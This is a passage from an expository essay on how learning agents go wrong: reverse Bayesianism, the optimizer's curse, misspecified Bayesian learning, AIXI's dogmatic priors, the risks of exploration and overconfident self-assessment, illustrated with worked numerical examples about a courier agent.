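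They call this "reverse Bayesianism" because it runs ordinary updating backwards. If the courier later learns that there was no theft, it divides 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 and gets back 0.6 and 0.4. The rule follows from the assumption that discovering a new outcome shouldn't change which of two acts the agent prefers if both acts have the same results wherever that outcome occurs. The rule also covers states that the agent once thought impossible, like the link between the bowls and yellow fever.

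The rule doesn't determine the 0.20 probability of theft, and the decision can depend on it. Suppose the early plane is worth 100, the next morning's plane 50 and a stolen parcel 0, while the back road is safe and worth 70. Before the discovery, the motorway was worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. If theft has probability q, the motorway is worth 80(1 − q). At q = 0.20 this is 64, so the courier should take the back road, but at q = 0.05 it is 76 and the motorway is still better. The two routes are equally good at q = 1/8. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either. That is fair, but an agent can still follow the rule perfectly and act foolishly because it guessed q badly.

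The proportional rule can also be wrong about the old outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone going to a cinema that shows only French and German films, without knowing whether the film will be a thriller or a comedy. They then realise that the difficulty of the language also matters. They are fairly sure that the owner, a simple-minded man, will have picked something easy, and they associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose they first gave each genre a probability of 0.5. If they now think that the language is easy with probability 0.8, and that 80 per cent of easy films and 30 per cent of difficult ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller should rise to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. It is therefore rational for the ratio of thriller to comedy to change from 1:1 to 7:3, although the proportional rule would keep it at 1:1.

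A defender could divide the change into two steps, noticing the new possibility and then learning from it, and keep the ratios fixed only in the first. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, makes a related division in response to counterexamples by Anna Mahtani, arguing that we need an account of how an agent's set of possibilities changes before we can say how its probabilities should extend to the new ones. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step in the two-step defence, since the filmgoer receives no evidence after noticing that difficulty matters. They also consider a weaker rule that preserves the old probabilities only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. This rule works better when a discovery adds new cases. In the film example, the old possibilities still cover everything because every film has some level of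 difficulty, so the weaker rule again keeps the two genres equal.

An agent that uses reverse Bayesianism internally might not appear to do so. Schipper (2025) describes an agent that has several candidate priors, gives each a degree of confidence and acts on the one it trusts most. A discovery changes its confidence in these priors. If two of them were almost tied, the agent may switch from one to the other, and its stated probabilities will then jump.

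### Expecting the unexpected

The conservationist can suspect that her list is incomplete even if she can't say what is missing. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to have missed something, and can expect to discover more possibilities without knowing what they will be. For example, they think the history of technology gives us reason to expect unforeseen consequences from storing captured carbon underground.

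An agent could represent this suspicion with a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of happens". To use it in a decision, the agent needs a probability for the catch-all and the payoff of each act if it is true. Suppose the courier, before it hears about the thieves, gives the catch-all a probability of 0.2. If the payoffs in that case are x for the motorway and y for the back road, the values are

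motorway: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2x = 64 + 0.2x

back road: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2y = 56 + 0.2y.

The back road is better only if y exceeds x by more than 40. With theft it does, since x is 0 and y is 70. But the courier hasn't thought of theft, so it doesn't know x or y. If it assumes that surprises affect both routes equally, the two terms cancel and it takes the motorway, as it would have without the catch-all. The catch-all changes the courier's choice only if the courier has some idea which route is more exposed to surprises.

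Economists have built models that infer a utility for unimagined consequences from an agent's choices. That utility would show how cautious the courier is, but not whether its caution is justified. Data from past trips can help more. If 10 of the courier's last 50 trips on unfamiliar roads ended in some way it hadn't listed, 0.2 is a reasonable probability for the catch-all, and the average score on those 10 trips is a reasonable payoff. The courier can make these estimates without having foreseen any of the surprises, but it needs similar cases to draw on. The method therefore gives little guidance on something like cooling the whole planet by reflecting sunlight, which nobody has tried. Even when there are similar cases, ten surprises may not include the rare one that matters most.

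A catch-all is also hard to update, because it is unclear how likely a late van would be if something unimagined were happening.

### What a wider search does

An agent can also try to miss less by searching more widely. If it could value every option exactly, considering an extra option would never make its choice worse, though the search would use time and computation. If it can only estimate those values, a wider search can lead to worse choices.

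Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an agent which picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if its estimates are right on average. Let μ be the true value of an option and V the agent's rating of it. Call the truly best option b and the top-rated one w. Then V(w) is at least V(b), because w has the top rating, and μ(w) is at most μ(b), because b is the best. It follows that

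V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The right-hand side is the error in the rating of b. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the errors, so this error averages zero. The left-hand side is how much the agent overrates its choice, so its average must be at least zero. That average is above zero whenever the agent might pick the wrong option.

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all n options are equally good. Set their true values to 0 and let the ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top rating is below x only if all n ratings are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single rating is below x. Differentiating gives the density of the top rating, so its average is

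E = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the normal density. For two options this equals 1/√π, or about 0.56. It is about 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The average grows slowly and never exceeds √(2 ln n), but it has no upper limit.

The effect weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, and corrected an error in the results in 2007. When the true values are equal, the average disappointment is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation of the noise apart, and to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. Across these three cases, the chance of choosing the best option rises from 33 to 73 to 98 per cent.

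### When the disappointment costs something

If all the options are equally good, the agent is disappointed but loses nothing, because no other choice was better. It can lose a lot if there is also a safe alternative. Suppose the courier knows that the back road is worth 70 and is considering several untried routes that are really worth 60 each. The errors in its ratings of those routes have a standard deviation of 10, and it chooses whichever option it rates highest.

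| Untried routes rated | Average overrating of the top one | Chance of rejecting the back road | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 68.4 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 29% | 67.1 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 82% | 61.8 |
| 100 | 25.1 | nearly 100% | 60.0 |

The courier with the widest search does worst, because each extra route is another chance for a bad option to be rated too highly. The courier would do better to use the extra computation to check its ratings. If it rates each of the ten routes four times, with independent errors, and takes the average, the standard deviation of the error falls to 5 and the chance of wrongly rejecting the back road falls from 82 to 21 per cent. Repeating the same mistaken calculation would not help, because it would produce the same error each time.

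A wide search is worth more when the options differ in quality. Suppose the options' true values and the agent's rating errors both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated of 10 options then has an average rating of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. With 1,000 options, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The agent finds a much better option by searching more widely, but also overrates it by more.

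Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, looked for this effect in 5,610 decisions about transport projects made between 2000 and 2014, each with up to 33 alternatives. Together, the chosen projects cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. They attribute only about 24 per cent of this overrun to estimates that were too low in general and the rest to selection, although people often blame such overruns on optimism or deliberate understatement. Nobody knows what the rejected alternatives would have cost, so this division depends on a statistical model of the missing costs. If the model is roughly right, training planners to be less optimistic would remove only a small part of the overrun.

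### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy is to treat a rating as evidence about an option's value and combine it with a prior. Suppose that true values have a mean of m and a standard deviation of τ, the rating errors have a standard deviation of σ, and both are normally distributed. After seeing a rating v, the agent should expect the true value to be

m + (v − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This moves every rating towards the mean, and noisier ratings further. For example, if untried routes have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, and σ is 10, the multiplier is 25/125 = 0.2. A route rated 75.4 shrinks to about 63, and the courier correctly stays on the back road. If the prior and σ are correct, the shrunken estimate is the average true value of options with that rating, so choosing the highest one no longer disappoints on average.

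When all the options have the same prior, shrinking doesn't change the ranking of the untried routes if their ratings are equally noisy, but it can if some are noisier than others. Suppose untried routes have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Route A has a rating of 90 with a noise standard deviation of 20, and route B has a rating of 80 with a noise standard deviation of 5. Route A shrinks to 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 66 and route B to 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 76. An agent that uses the raw ratings picks A and does 10 points worse on average than if it had picked B. Choosing the highest rating favours the options the agent knows least about, which will often be the ones it has only just thought of.

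The agent can estimate the mean and spread of the true values from the ratings of all the options together, with a hierarchical model, so it doesn't have to know them beforehand. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a similar article a year later. But the agent still needs to know how noisy its ratings are. If the courier believes that the noise for route A is also 5, it shrinks its rating of 90 only to 84 and still picks the wrong route.

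The courier could try to estimate the noise in its ratings by comparing old ratings with results, but it has results only for the routes it took. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö show that the effects of selection tend to look like a general bias when standard regression is applied to such records. A courier that usually chooses among ten equally good routes might find that it overrated its choices by 15 points on average, and start subtracting 15 from every rating. If it later rates only two untried routes, the higher-rated one will be overrated by only about 6 points on average. Subtracting 15 will then undervalue that route by about 9, and the courier may reject it even if it is better than the back road.

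## False beliefs about the world that survive more evidence

An agent that has thought of every option can still be wrong about their consequences. More evidence often corrects such mistakes, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem suggests, but in two cases it doesn't. The truth may not be among the agent's hypotheses, in which case more data can make the agent more certain of something false. The agent may also have the true hypothesis but never do anything that would test it.

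### A coin the agent can't describe

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and an agent is sure that the figure is either 50 or 80 per cent. It starts by giving each a probability of one half. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the odds in favour of 50 per cent are

0.5^100 / (0.8^60 × 0.2^40) ≈ 4,700 to 1.

After 1,000 flips with 600 heads, the odds are about 5 × 10^36 to 1. The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a large, representative sample and is now practically certain of something false.

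Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, described what happens in general. As the data accumulate, the agent's probability concentrates on a set of hypotheses that he called the asymptotic carrier. If the model is correct, this set contains only the truth. If it isn't, the set contains the hypotheses closest to the truth, and Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, explain the measure of closeness, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true process p and a hypothesis q it is

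D(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), summed over the possible observations x.

This is the average, over the observations that p actually produces, of how much more probable p made them than q did, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero only when q matches p. For the coin, the two divergences are

for 50 per cent: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

for 80 per cent: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105.

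The 50 per cent hypothesis has the smaller divergence, and it prevails because flips raise the logarithm of its odds on average. Heads adds ln(0.5/0.8), or −0.47, and tails adds ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. With 60 per cent heads, the average is about 0.085 per flip, which is the difference between the two divergences. By the law of large numbers, the total keeps growing at about that rate, so the probability of the 80 per cent hypothesis goes to zero.

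The hypothesis with the smallest divergence isn't always the one numerically closest to the truth. If the coin landed heads 65.5 per cent of the time, 80 per cent would be closer, but the agent would still settle on 50 per cent. The 80 per cent hypothesis gives tails a probability of only 20 per cent, so each tail counts heavily against it.

Berk also showed that the agent's beliefs need not settle. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent considers only two possible chances of heads, 40 and 60 per cent, which are equally far from the truth. The odds between them then depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which keeps changing sign. After 10,000 flips the difference is typically around 100 either way, which makes the odds about 4 × 10^17 to 1. The agent will be almost certain of one hypothesis, later almost certain of the other, and will keep switching for ever.

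### Whether the agent could notice

Widening the agent's set of hypotheses helps only if the additions come closer to the truth than what it already had. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version of Berk's result for sets too rich to describe with any finite list of numbers, so a large set does not by itself protect the agent from false beliefs. A hypothesis that is closer to the truth can start with a very small prior probability. If the agent had given 60 per cent a prior probability of one in a million, that hypothesis would typically have drawn level with 50 per cent after about 650 flips, and another 340 would have put it ahead by 1,000 to 1.

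A statistician would see sooner that something is wrong with the hypothesis, because a fair coin gives 600 or more heads in 1,000 flips less than once in a billion tries. Bayes' rule alone doesn't reveal this, because it only compares the agent's hypotheses with one another. A more capable agent could also check how well its best hypothesis fits the data, and look for new ones when the fit is bad.

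An agent that tests its model can still miss an error if it checks the wrong thing. The courier that ignores the day of the week expects jams on 20 per cent of afternoons, which is how often they occur. Only a check of when they occur would show that they all fall on Fridays. An agent's model can also be misspecified about the agent itself, as when it is certain of an inflated estimate of its own ability.

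### Better predictions and worse choices

Suppose the agent can pay $55 before each flip for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. The ticket is worth $60. At first the agent gives 50 and 80 per cent equal probability, so it expects heads with probability 0.65, buys the ticket and gains $5 on average. After a few hundred flips it is sure of 50 per cent and refuses to buy. It now makes a worse decision, even though the data have led it to the hypothesis that better predicts the coin.

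If tickets cost $62, the same data would help, because the agent would stop buying tickets that lose $2 on average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts and does not include prices. Whether a better prediction leads to a better choice depends on the decision.

In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani examine a similar conflict in a population. Each generation forms its beliefs from its own model and the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better actions become more common. An established false model can then persist even when some people adopt an alternative that fits the data better, because the alternative leads them to choose an action with a lower payoff. So selection for good results, which Omohundro expected to push agents towards rationality, can preserve a mistaken view of the world.

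Exact reasoning can even be a disadvantage. Bervoets and colleagues study an agent that moves only part of the way towards the answer Bayes' rule gives:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update.

The weight γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n after n observations. The cautious agent's forecasts provably converge to those of the best mixture of its hypotheses, while an exact Bayesian's forecasts converge to those of the best single hypothesis. A mixture with weight two thirds on 50 per cent and one third on 80 per cent gives 60 per cent, so the cautious agent eventually forecasts the coin correctly. It buys the ticket at $55 and refuses it at $62. Its forecasts would get worse if it used extra computation to update exactly.

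The cautious agent still has no hypothesis that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. It predicts correctly because two errors balance, and this works only when some mixture of its hypotheses comes close to the truth. If the coin landed heads 40 per cent of the time, the agent would settle on 50 per cent. Caution would not help the courier either, because all its hypotheses, and therefore all mixtures of them, treat Friday like any other day.

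### Beliefs that nothing tests

The agent in the coin example had evidence against its belief, but the courier that underrates the back road has none, because it always takes the motorway. Its forecasts match its records, and a thousand more trips would only give it a more precise estimate of the motorway's value.

When several agents are involved, economists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it by two conditions. Each player's strategy is a best response to what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while they all play this way. Beliefs about what would happen if someone acted differently can be wrong. For example, a baker may stay out of a town because she thinks the baker already there would start a price war. If he would have left his prices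 alone, she misses out on profit every year, but she will never see anything that contradicts her belief.

### An ideal agent with a bad prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that even an agent with no shortage of hypotheses or computing power can get stuck like this. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses cover every environment that a computer program could simulate, and it gives each of them a positive prior probability. It updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, giving later rewards less weight. No real computer could do these calculations. AIXI also has no model of itself, which causes different problems.

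Suppose such an agent has a habit that gives it a reward of 0.3 at every step. If it ever deviates, it will receive either 1 at every step forever or 0 at every step forever, and it assigns probability p to the second case. It therefore expects 1 − p per step from deviating, so if p is above 0.7 it never deviates, even if deviating would in fact give it 1 at every step.

While the agent keeps to the habit, p can't change. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.3 for the next step, so Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same number. If deviating would give a reward of 1, the agent loses 0.7 at every step and never finds out. Extra computation doesn't help, because the agent has already worked out the exact consequences of its beliefs.

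Good's theorem about free information doesn't help here, because the agent can test the deviation only by making it. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can return to its habit afterwards. Suppose a bad deviation loses it only one step's reward before it can return, and each step's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. A bad trial is then worth the equivalent of 0.27 per step, so a trial with probability p of failing is worth (1 − p) + 0.27p. This exceeds the habit's 0.3 unless p is above about 0.96. An agent that thought the deviation 90 per cent likely to fail would therefore try it if failure were temporary, but not if it were permanent.

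Leike and Hutter's theorem extends the permanent case to any policy, or rule for acting, that a computer could follow. They construct an environment that behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect while AIXI follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once AIXI departs from it. They give this environment nearly all the prior weight, in a ratio of 1 to some small number ε against everything else. Following the policy never reduces that weight, because the punishing environment predicts the same observations as the rest. Departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), so AIXI sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than ε from it. With ε = 0.01, AIXI would keep following a policy worth 0.02 in a world where another policy earned nearly 1.

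They call this a dogmatic prior. With some dogmatic priors, AIXI guesses only a third of the binary digits in a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half. A dogmatic prior can also bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately, and its errors are all about actions it doesn't take.

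The result matters because computer scientists had hoped that the choice of prior would stop mattering as evidence accumulated. AIXI's usual prior favours environments with short programs, and how short a program is depends on the programming language. For an agent that only predicts, changing the language adds at most a constant to the total number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that no such guarantee exists for an agent whose actions affect what it sees. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of environments that don't include the agent's own overall expectation, so the problem doesn't depend on including it.

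Leike and Hutter themselves call these priors unnatural, and nobody would deliberately give 99 per cent of the weight to a world that punishes every departure from one routine. But there is no agreed account of what a natural prior would be, and Markus Müller tried to derive one in 2010 and failed. Some agents also avoid the problem. An agent that cares only about its next reward can't be deterred by the threat of a bad future, and one that can always recover from its mistakes and grows more patient over time eventually acts optimally in certain standard environments.

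*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which a much less peculiar prior also leaves an agent stuck. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 before some unknown date and 1 afterwards, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to the date never coming. A failed trial wastes only one step. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile, because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the date will never come, and another trial is then worth less than 0.46, so it stops trying for good. If the date turns out to be step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on, although by its own probabilities it was right to stop.

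### The risks of exploring

Leike and Hutter agree that it would help for the agent to explore, which means trying actions that look inferior in order to learn about them. An agent that discounts the future starts to exploit what it knows before it has learned enough to overcome its prior, and an added rule for exploring can correct this.

One such rule is Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. In the example of the habit with p = 0.8, it has a 20 per cent chance of deviating each time it picks, and an 89 per cent chance of deviating at least once in ten picks. The agent escapes if deviating yields 1, but ruins itself if deviating yields 0. By its own probabilities the gamble is a bad one, because it gives up 0.3 per step for an expected 0.2.

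Cohen and colleagues prove that this danger is general. Theories of exploration usually aim for asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every computable environment the agent's prospects eventually become as good as possible given where it has ended up. Even an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap satisfies this automatically. They show that in a world where no course of action earns nearly maximal reward forever, an agent that satisfies the strong form of this requirement will with probability 1 be either destroyed or "incapacitated".

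The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every plan. Suppose it tries a plan nine times and then gives it up. Some computable environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward for ever after the tenth try. An agent that must do well in every computable environment can't ignore that possibility, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after each later try. Because the agent never stops trying any plan, if one plan carries a 1 per cent risk of destroying it at every try, the agent's chance of surviving for ever is zero.

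Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. A child who tested every idea like this would die young.

An agent is "incapacitated" if, after some point, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction. This would be no loss for a chess program, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it would be a severe loss for a person or an autopilot, because even a pen gives people the means to harm themselves. The theorem doesn't establish how severe the loss would be, so that part of the conclusion rests on their judgement about what capable agents can normally do.

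Much of the research on learning by trial and error avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other, and so can undo every mistake. This assumption is more reasonable for a board game than for a road. The courier can safely make this assumption when deciding whether to try the back road once, since the worst likely result is a late parcel, but not when deciding whether to try a flooded bridge. To explore sensibly, the courier has to know which trials it can recover from, and its beliefs about that may also be false.

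Engineers can reduce the risk by letting an agent practise in a simulator, having it copy an expert, or restricting it to actions from which it can probably return. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over when it expects to learn more, so it does so less often as it runs out of things to learn. They prove that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

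This approach is only as safe as the mentor, who needs to avoid disasters but doesn't need to be an expert. The guarantee is also much weaker than optimality, because if the mentor never takes the back road, Mentee may never learn how good it is.

### AI agents that choose business strategies

In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (*Strategy Science*, 2026), Neshenko and Ryall apply self-confirming equilibrium to a mathematical model of firms that let AI agents choose their business models. Each agent has a catalogue of business models and a set of theories about the results each would produce. Every period, it updates the probabilities of its theories by Bayes' rule, forecasts results some way ahead and picks the business model that looks best. It sees the results only of the one it picks.

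The assumptions favour the agents, who calculate without error and have the correct theory among those they consider. The catalogue may contain trillions of options. Neshenko and Ryall nevertheless prove that, after some finite time, the market comes as close as one likes to a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent's forecasts about what it actually does are nearly perfect, and its choices are the best available according to those forecasts, but its forecasts about everything else may still be wrong. The proof that false beliefs can persist in this way relies on a version of the merging of opinions, the kind of theorem that also supports the optimistic view of learning.

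They illustrate this with two firms that sell the same product at a unit cost of 10. The price is 100 minus the firms' combined output, and each firm can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. The price a firm records is correct 90 per cent of the time and is otherwise one of five other values at random. Both agents begin with the forecasts in the second column, so both choose 22.5 units. The last two columns follow from the example's numbers.

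| Output | Profit forecast at the start | Forecast after many periods | True average profit if the rival makes 22.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 837 | 959 | 959 |
| 30 | 778 | 778 | 1,080 |
| 45 | 534 | 534 | 1,026 |

Experience raises the forecast for 22.5 units until it is exactly right, which makes the other two options look even worse by comparison. Either firm could earn about 120 more per period by producing 30. The rival would keep producing 22.5, because its forecast for that output would fall only towards 810, still above the 778 it expects from 30. Both firms earn more in this state than the 882 or so they would each earn if both produced 30, so neither sees any sign that something is wrong.

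Scaling up this model does little to free the agents from false beliefs, because the theorem holds for any finite catalogue and any finite planning horizon. A larger catalogue gives an agent more business models to choose from at the start, and it may try many new ones early on, but it stops long before it has tried them all. Neshenko and Ryall also expect AI to bring markets to this state faster than human managers would.

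The remedy in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* is for a human manager to add a business model missing from the catalogue, which restarts the learning. A manager whose firm already earns high profits may prefer not to, since the disturbance could set off fierce competition. The paper assumes that people can sense what is missing from a catalogue and that present AI systems can't. The theorem doesn't prove this assumption, and much of the evidence cited for it comes from tests that predate current systems.

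The example also suggests a simpler remedy. The agents' catalogues already contain the better option, but the agents fail to find it because they explore only when their own forecasts make exploring look worthwhile. A rule that made one firm produce 30 units for a few dozen periods would correct its forecast. If the trial went badly, the firm would lose some profit and could go back to 22.5.

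## How overrating oneself misdirects learning

The two firms in the last example were wrong only about output levels they never tried. An agent that is wrong about itself can also be misled by the results of its everyday actions. If it overrates its ability, its results will keep falling short of its expectations. It may then blame something else for the shortfall and change behaviour that was working.

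Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, worked out when overrating oneself misdirects learning. One of their examples is a team member who thinks too highly of himself. When the team does worse than he expected, he concludes that his teammates are less talented or lazier than he had thought, and takes more control. This makes the team do worse still, so he lowers his opinion of his teammates further and takes even more control. They call this self-defeating learning, because he would have done better if he had been unable to act on what he learned.

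### How the error grows

Suppose the courier program shares its work with a warehouse crew, and its average daily score is

q = a + φ − L(e − φ).

Here a is the program's own skill, φ is the crew's competence, and e is how much of the work the program leaves to the crew. L is the loss from leaving them too much or too little. It is zero when e = φ and grows with the gap between them. Random noise raises or lowers each day's score. The program sees only the score, so it can't tell directly whether it chose e well.

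The program is certain that its skill is higher than it is, but it otherwise reasons well. It updates its beliefs about φ by Bayes' rule and always takes the action that looks best, which is to set e equal to its estimate of φ.

Suppose skill and competence are measured on scales where the true values of a and φ are both 0, but the program believes that a = 1. Suppose also that the loss is half the gap, so that L(x) = 0.5|x|. (Heidhues and colleagues assume a smooth loss function, but it can be as close to this one as we like.) If the program starts with the right estimate, φ = 0, it takes the right action, e = 0. It expects an average score of 1 but gets 0. Because it never revises its belief about its own skill, it looks for a value of φ that explains the result. If φ were −0.67, e = 0 would leave the crew too much work, and the average score would be 1 − 0.67 − 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0. The program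 therefore lowers its estimate of φ to −0.67 and takes some of the crew's work away.

The table continues the process. It assumes that each stage lasts long enough for its results to outweigh all the earlier ones.

| Stage | Action e | Expected score | Actual average score | New estimate of φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1.11 |
| 3 | −1.11 | −0.11 | −0.56 | −1.41 |
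| 4 | −1.41 | −0.41 | −0.70 | −1.60 |
| Limit | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

### Where the belief settles

Heidhues and colleagues call a belief stable if an agent that acts on it gets, on average, exactly the output it expects. When the program acts on an estimate φ, it expects to score 1 + φ, because it thinks it has matched the crew's share to their competence and will lose nothing. Its actual score is −L(φ). If the loss is k times the gap, then for an estimate below zero the two are equal when

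1 + φ = kφ, which gives φ = −1/(1 − k).

The program therefore underrates the crew by 1/(1 − k) and loses k/(1 − k) a day. With k = 0.5, it underrates the crew by 2 and loses 1 a day. With k = 0.9, it underrates the crew by 10 and loses 9 a day, though it overrates itself by only 1 in both cases.

A stable belief is an example of a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016 to describe agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, gives a version for problems in which today's action also affects tomorrow's situation. In either version, the agent believes the hypothesis that best fits the data its own actions produce, and its actions are the best ones according to that hypothesis. If it takes action e with frequency σ(e), the best-fitting hypothesis h minimises

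Σ σ(e) D(pₑ, hₑ), summed over the actions e,

where pₑ is the true distribution of results after action e, hₑ is the distribution that h predicts, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Berk's theorem covered agents that only watch. Here the agent's actions determine which data it sees, and the data determine which hypothesis fits and so which actions it takes. A self-confirming belief has to match what the agent sees exactly, whereas a Berk–Nash equilibrium requires only the best available fit. The courier's stable belief meets both standards, since it predicts the scores perfectly.

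Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, their agent settles on the stable belief with probability 1. The agent eventually rules out extreme values of φ, which limits the actions it will take. This narrower range of actions limits the results it can get, so it can rule out more values, until only one is left. If output is linear in the external factor, they prove the same for an agent that plans ahead and would give up some output now for useful information. Such an agent becomes nearly certain of φ and then sees almost nothing to gain from experiments.

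### The cost of being free to act

Now suppose e is fixed at 0. The program's estimate of the crew falls to −0.67 and stays there. That estimate is still wrong, but the program takes the right action, so it loses nothing. It also predicts its score correctly, so it would choose correctly between this job and another with a known score.

An overconfident program that is free to change e can do so when it shouldn't, or do so too late. Suppose the other job is worth −0.5. A program that judged itself correctly would stay with the crew and score 0. The overconfident program expects 1 at first, but its expectation falls towards −1, so its overconfidence eventually leads it to take the worse job. If the other job is worth 0.5, an accurate program takes it at once, while the overconfident one stays until its expectation falls below 0.5. Heidhues and colleagues predict that overconfident people will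 switch tasks too often. Each new task gives them new circumstances to blame, which may help explain why they are slow to learn about themselves.

### Why higher stakes make the error worse

We might expect an agent to end up closer to the truth when mistakes are expensive. In this model it ends up further away. The program's estimate of the crew has to explain the whole shortfall. One point is missing because the program is less skilled than it thinks, and more is missing because it gives the crew too little work. The second part is k times the error in the estimate, so

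error = 1 + k × error = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

With a larger k, the same misjudgement of the crew lowers the score by more. The program doesn't attribute this loss to its own misjudgement, so it has to lower its estimate of the crew even further to explain the score. Heidhues and colleagues prove for a broad class of output functions that the stable belief moves further from the truth if wrong actions reduce output by more but the best actions and their results stay the same. In the courier example, k must be below 1, because at 1 or above no estimate would explain the shortfall and the program's estimate of the crew would keep falling.

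More data only brings the program closer to its stable belief, and more computation can't improve its choices while it is certain of the wrong skill level. More skill can help a great deal if the program's estimate of its skill doesn't rise to match. Suppose k = 0.9 and training raises its true skill from 0 to 0.5, while it still believes its skill is 1. It now overrates itself by half as much, so its loss falls from 9 to 4.5 and its score rises from −9 to −4. If the training also raises that estimate by 0.5, its score rises only to −8.5.

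### Underrating oneself

Now suppose the program underrates itself by 1, with k = 0.5. It starts at e = 0, expects −1 and averages 0, so it raises its estimate of the crew to 2. It then leaves the crew too much work and averages −1, when it had expected 1. This shortfall leads it to lower its estimate to 0.67. It then expects −0.33 and averages −0.33, so its estimate stops changing.

In general the estimate settles 1/(1 + k) above the truth, and the loss is k/(1 + k). Heidhues and colleagues prove that in this model the loss from underrating oneself is always smaller than the amount of the underrating. In both cases the program does not account for the loss caused by its choice of e. If it overrates itself, this loss pushes its results further below what it expected. If it underrates itself, the loss reduces the amount by which its results exceed what it expected, which pulls its estimate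 back towards the truth.

| | Error about the crew if e stays at 0 | Error if the program chooses e | Daily loss if it chooses e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates itself by 1, k = 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |
| Underrates itself by 1, k = 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Overrates itself by 1, k = 0.9 | 0.53 | 10 | 9 |
| Underrates itself by 1, k = 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Underrating oneself can also be a serious fault. The courier that avoids the back road because it underrates its driving gets no results that could correct its estimate. The program in this example does get such results, because it has to work with the crew every day, however it rates itself.

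### When overconfidence does no lasting harm

Suppose the program no longer decides how to divide the work and chooses only its own level of effort, and the best level depends on the team's total ability, a + φ. If the program overrates itself by 1, it will come to underrate the crew by 1. Its estimate of the total will be correct, so it will choose the right level of effort.

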